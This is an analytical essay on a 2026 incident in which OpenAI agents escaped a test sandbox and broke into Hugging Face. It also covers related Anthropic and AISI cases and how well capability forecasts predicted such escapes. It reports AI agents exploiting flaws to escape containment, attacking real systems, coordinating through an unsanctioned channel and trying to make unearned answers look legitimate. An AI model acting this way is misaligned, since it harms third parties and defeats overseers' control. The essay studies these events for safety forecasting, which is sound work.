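| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert and that an internal team had noticed agents on the internet a month earlier.

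OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the week of the attack. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel the agents were not supposed to have, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. In its own analysis, Hugging Face found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

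The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. On 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take over a machine that their test environment ran on, so the incident also included a kind of attack that quick patching can prevent.

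OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, Forlini notes. OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitoring.

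OpenAI then locked away Internal Model 1 and delayed other work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

The benchmark helped create the motive for the attack. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. OpenAI first said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check whether answers looked legitimate, so the attack could not have earned the agents any points.

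### Cases where the door was open

Other models reached the internet during tests in 2026 without having to get past a barrier. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All six took place in or around Irregular's test environment, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

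The attacks relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, but they still did damage. In one case, malicious code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. However, the models did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic contrasts this "open path" with the novel flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

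AISI had deliberately given agents internet access in the tests where they acted against real people and organisations. It reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox itself. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), although both models consistently take over AISI's corporate range. Ten runs with such actions are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that the models differed more in inclination than in capability.

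Any count used to check a forecast of zero-day escapes should therefore exclude these cases. A forecaster who included them would find several "escapes" in 2026, most of which depended on how testers had configured a network.

### The forecasts against the date

The worked example with Lyptus's trend started from models released in February 2026 and gave four dates, from about the start of September 2026 to November 2028. The Hugging Face breach came in mid-July 2026, about seven weeks before the earliest date and 28 months before the latest. Both gaps grow by another month and a half if the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, counts as the escape. In its summary, OpenAI calls the method used that day an exploit but does not say whether the flaw was a zero-day, so July is the safer date for the comparison.

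The earliest forecast date was off by only seven weeks, but it assumed that escaping would be as hard as a task that takes an expert 24 hours. Nobody has measured how long an expert would have needed to escape. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon of 3.1 or 10.5 hours, depending on the token budget, would have grown to about 6 or 20 hours by early July. The trend was about right if the escape was equivalent to a 20-hour task. If it was equivalent to 176 hours, the other target in the example, the horizon would have had to double roughly every five weeks to reach that by then.

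AISI's fitted trend would have given even less warning. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached only about an hour by July 2026. But by May, AISI knew that the newest models had exceeded this trend and that Mythos Preview could take over its 20-hour corporate range. AISI had not offered its curve as a prediction, so the incident did not contradict an AISI forecast.

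Someone who thought the 20-hour range was a fair stand-in for an escape could have correctly concluded from the scores in May that models were ready, although the fitted curve would have suggested that they were not.

Dean's forecast is easier to score because it included probabilities. For December 2026, he gave a 1% chance that a model at the leading US company would be able to take over some of the company's computers for unmonitored work, and less than 1% that it could copy itself out. Five months before that date, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster. Whether they did "unmonitored work" in Dean's sense is arguable, and OpenAI's account does not describe any model copying itself out. If the takeover counts, it is fairly strong evidence that 1% was too low, because a forecaster who had said 20% would have given the event 20 times the probability.

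#### What one event can show

The same arithmetic doesn't work for a horizon curve, which relates dates to task lengths. The escape's task length is unknown, so almost any curve can be made to fit by assuming a suitable length. Even if the length were known, the escape could have come from a model with a 50% chance of success or from a lucky one with a 2% chance. To test a curve, forecasters would need many escape attempts, including failures, against barriers of known difficulty.

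The date of the first known escape also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth setup-error case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. Forecasters need totals like this to estimate how often escapes happen, but most of those transcripts probably came from models with no reason to look for a way out. If other developers haven't searched as widely, their records could still contain an earlier escape.

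### Why the dates came out late

#### Effort

The models in the July incident had far more computation available than the models tested for the published horizons. OpenAI says they used a substantial amount of computation to find a way onto the internet, and Forlini reports that some had reasoning budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's public products. In Lyptus's tests, a fivefold increase in tokens had more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon. If another fivefold increase had raised it by the same factor, the horizon would have been about 36 hours in February, already past the 24-hour target.

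Repetition could explain a harder escape too. On the simple curve from the worked example, a model with a 20-hour horizon has about a 10% chance of completing a 176-hour task. Seven independent attempts would give it roughly an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI had many more than seven agents running. Their attempts weren't independent, because the agents passed on discoveries and continued one another's work, but this cooperation may have helped them. The usual formula for repeated attempts leaves it out, as does a benchmark that runs each agent alone.

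#### An unreleased model

Horizon trends use each model's public release date, but Internal Model 1 was never released publicly, and its developer still had to contain it in sandboxes. If a company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, a forecast based on release dates will be three months late for containment at that company. That delay is longer than the seven weeks in question.

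Published scores were out of date in another way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had together answered 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks correctly, while Wang and colleagues had reported models solving 239. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counted a flag as correct however the model had obtained it. Still, outsiders relying on the paper would have had a poor idea of what OpenAI's models could already do.

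#### The trend and the target

A faster trend would also bring the forecast closer to the actual date of the breach. Replacing Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months with AISI's 4.7 moves the earliest date in the worked example to late July, within two weeks of the breach. But this combines one group's starting point with another's growth rate after the event, so it proves nothing about either. Epoch AI's index of exploit-writing skill provides better evidence of faster growth, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend.

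The 176-hour target was probably too long, because it came from exploits that had to work reliably for customers. The agents also needed only one usable flaw, and OpenAI reported several vulnerabilities to the maker of the software that stood between the models and the internet. How long an escape takes depends on the easiest flaw within reach, which may be much easier to exploit than the typical one.

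We can't tell from the public record how much each cause contributed to the miss. Effort and the unreleased model are the most convincing explanations, because either could account for the seven weeks and OpenAI confirms that both were present. Neither would appear on a chart of public models tested under a fixed token cap.

### More skill, fewer escapes

Even a perfect forecast of models' ability to break out would have missed changes in how often they try. At OpenAI, training may have made attempts more common. During a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they had no legitimate reason to access, and some earned rewards for it.

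In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, models broke sandbox limits less often as they got better at hacking. The company tests whether models in a deliberately weakened sandbox will use credentials or files from outside it. The rate fell from 39% for Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2, reports Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

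Because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox, the rate reflects inclination more than skill. If the same fall applied to real escape attempts, the model's chance of success per attempt would have to rise about 13-fold for the overall risk to stay the same. On these figures, forecasts based on skill alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in OpenAI's decoy test.

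At a rate of 3.1%, a company that runs a model through 100 independent scenarios like these has about a 96% chance of at least one case. Ordinary work should involve fewer temptations than the test, so the real rate is presumably lower, but nobody has published it.

The figure also depends on what testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of this kind, in which something outside a weakened sandbox would help the model finish a routine task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. Simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. An operator can therefore change the odds of an escape more than tenfold without changing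 the model, and trends in model scores would not reflect the difference.

Mythos 5.2 may also behave better when it suspects a test. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that such a suspicion had shaped a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Opus 5.5 had a lower figure, 36%, but nearly the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2. This is weak evidence that suspicion doesn't explain most of the fall from 39%, though the audits and the sandbox test are different exercises.

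### Was it a surprise?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, though it gives no date. It had earlier described the incident as unprecedented, which could be true even if tests had already shown the skills involved.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that several benchmarks and expert assessments had led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards off, though the details would have been hard to predict. It counts at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the attack and notes that models had already found and combined flaws during tests. It treats the models' choice to attack separately from their ability to do so.

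The argument is persuasive about ability but gives little support to forecasts that give a date. Some of the results Epoch AI cites are for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, so those results could have given the public a few weeks' notice at best. The evidence also consists of the newest models' high scores, which broke from the earlier trend. Epoch AI itself says this break makes it hard to tell how long models with downloadable weights will take to catch up.

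Sceptics put more weight on the test conditions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in AISI's tests attacked real targets, since AISI had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters. He was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Anthropic similarly regards its cases at Irregular as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

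That objection is strong for the cases where the containment already had an opening. It explains only part of what happened at OpenAI. Staff there had missed warnings since May, safeguards were reduced, and the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Those conditions help explain why the agents looked for a way out and why nobody stopped them in time. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and believed it would hold, and the models still had to find a previously unreported flaw in it.
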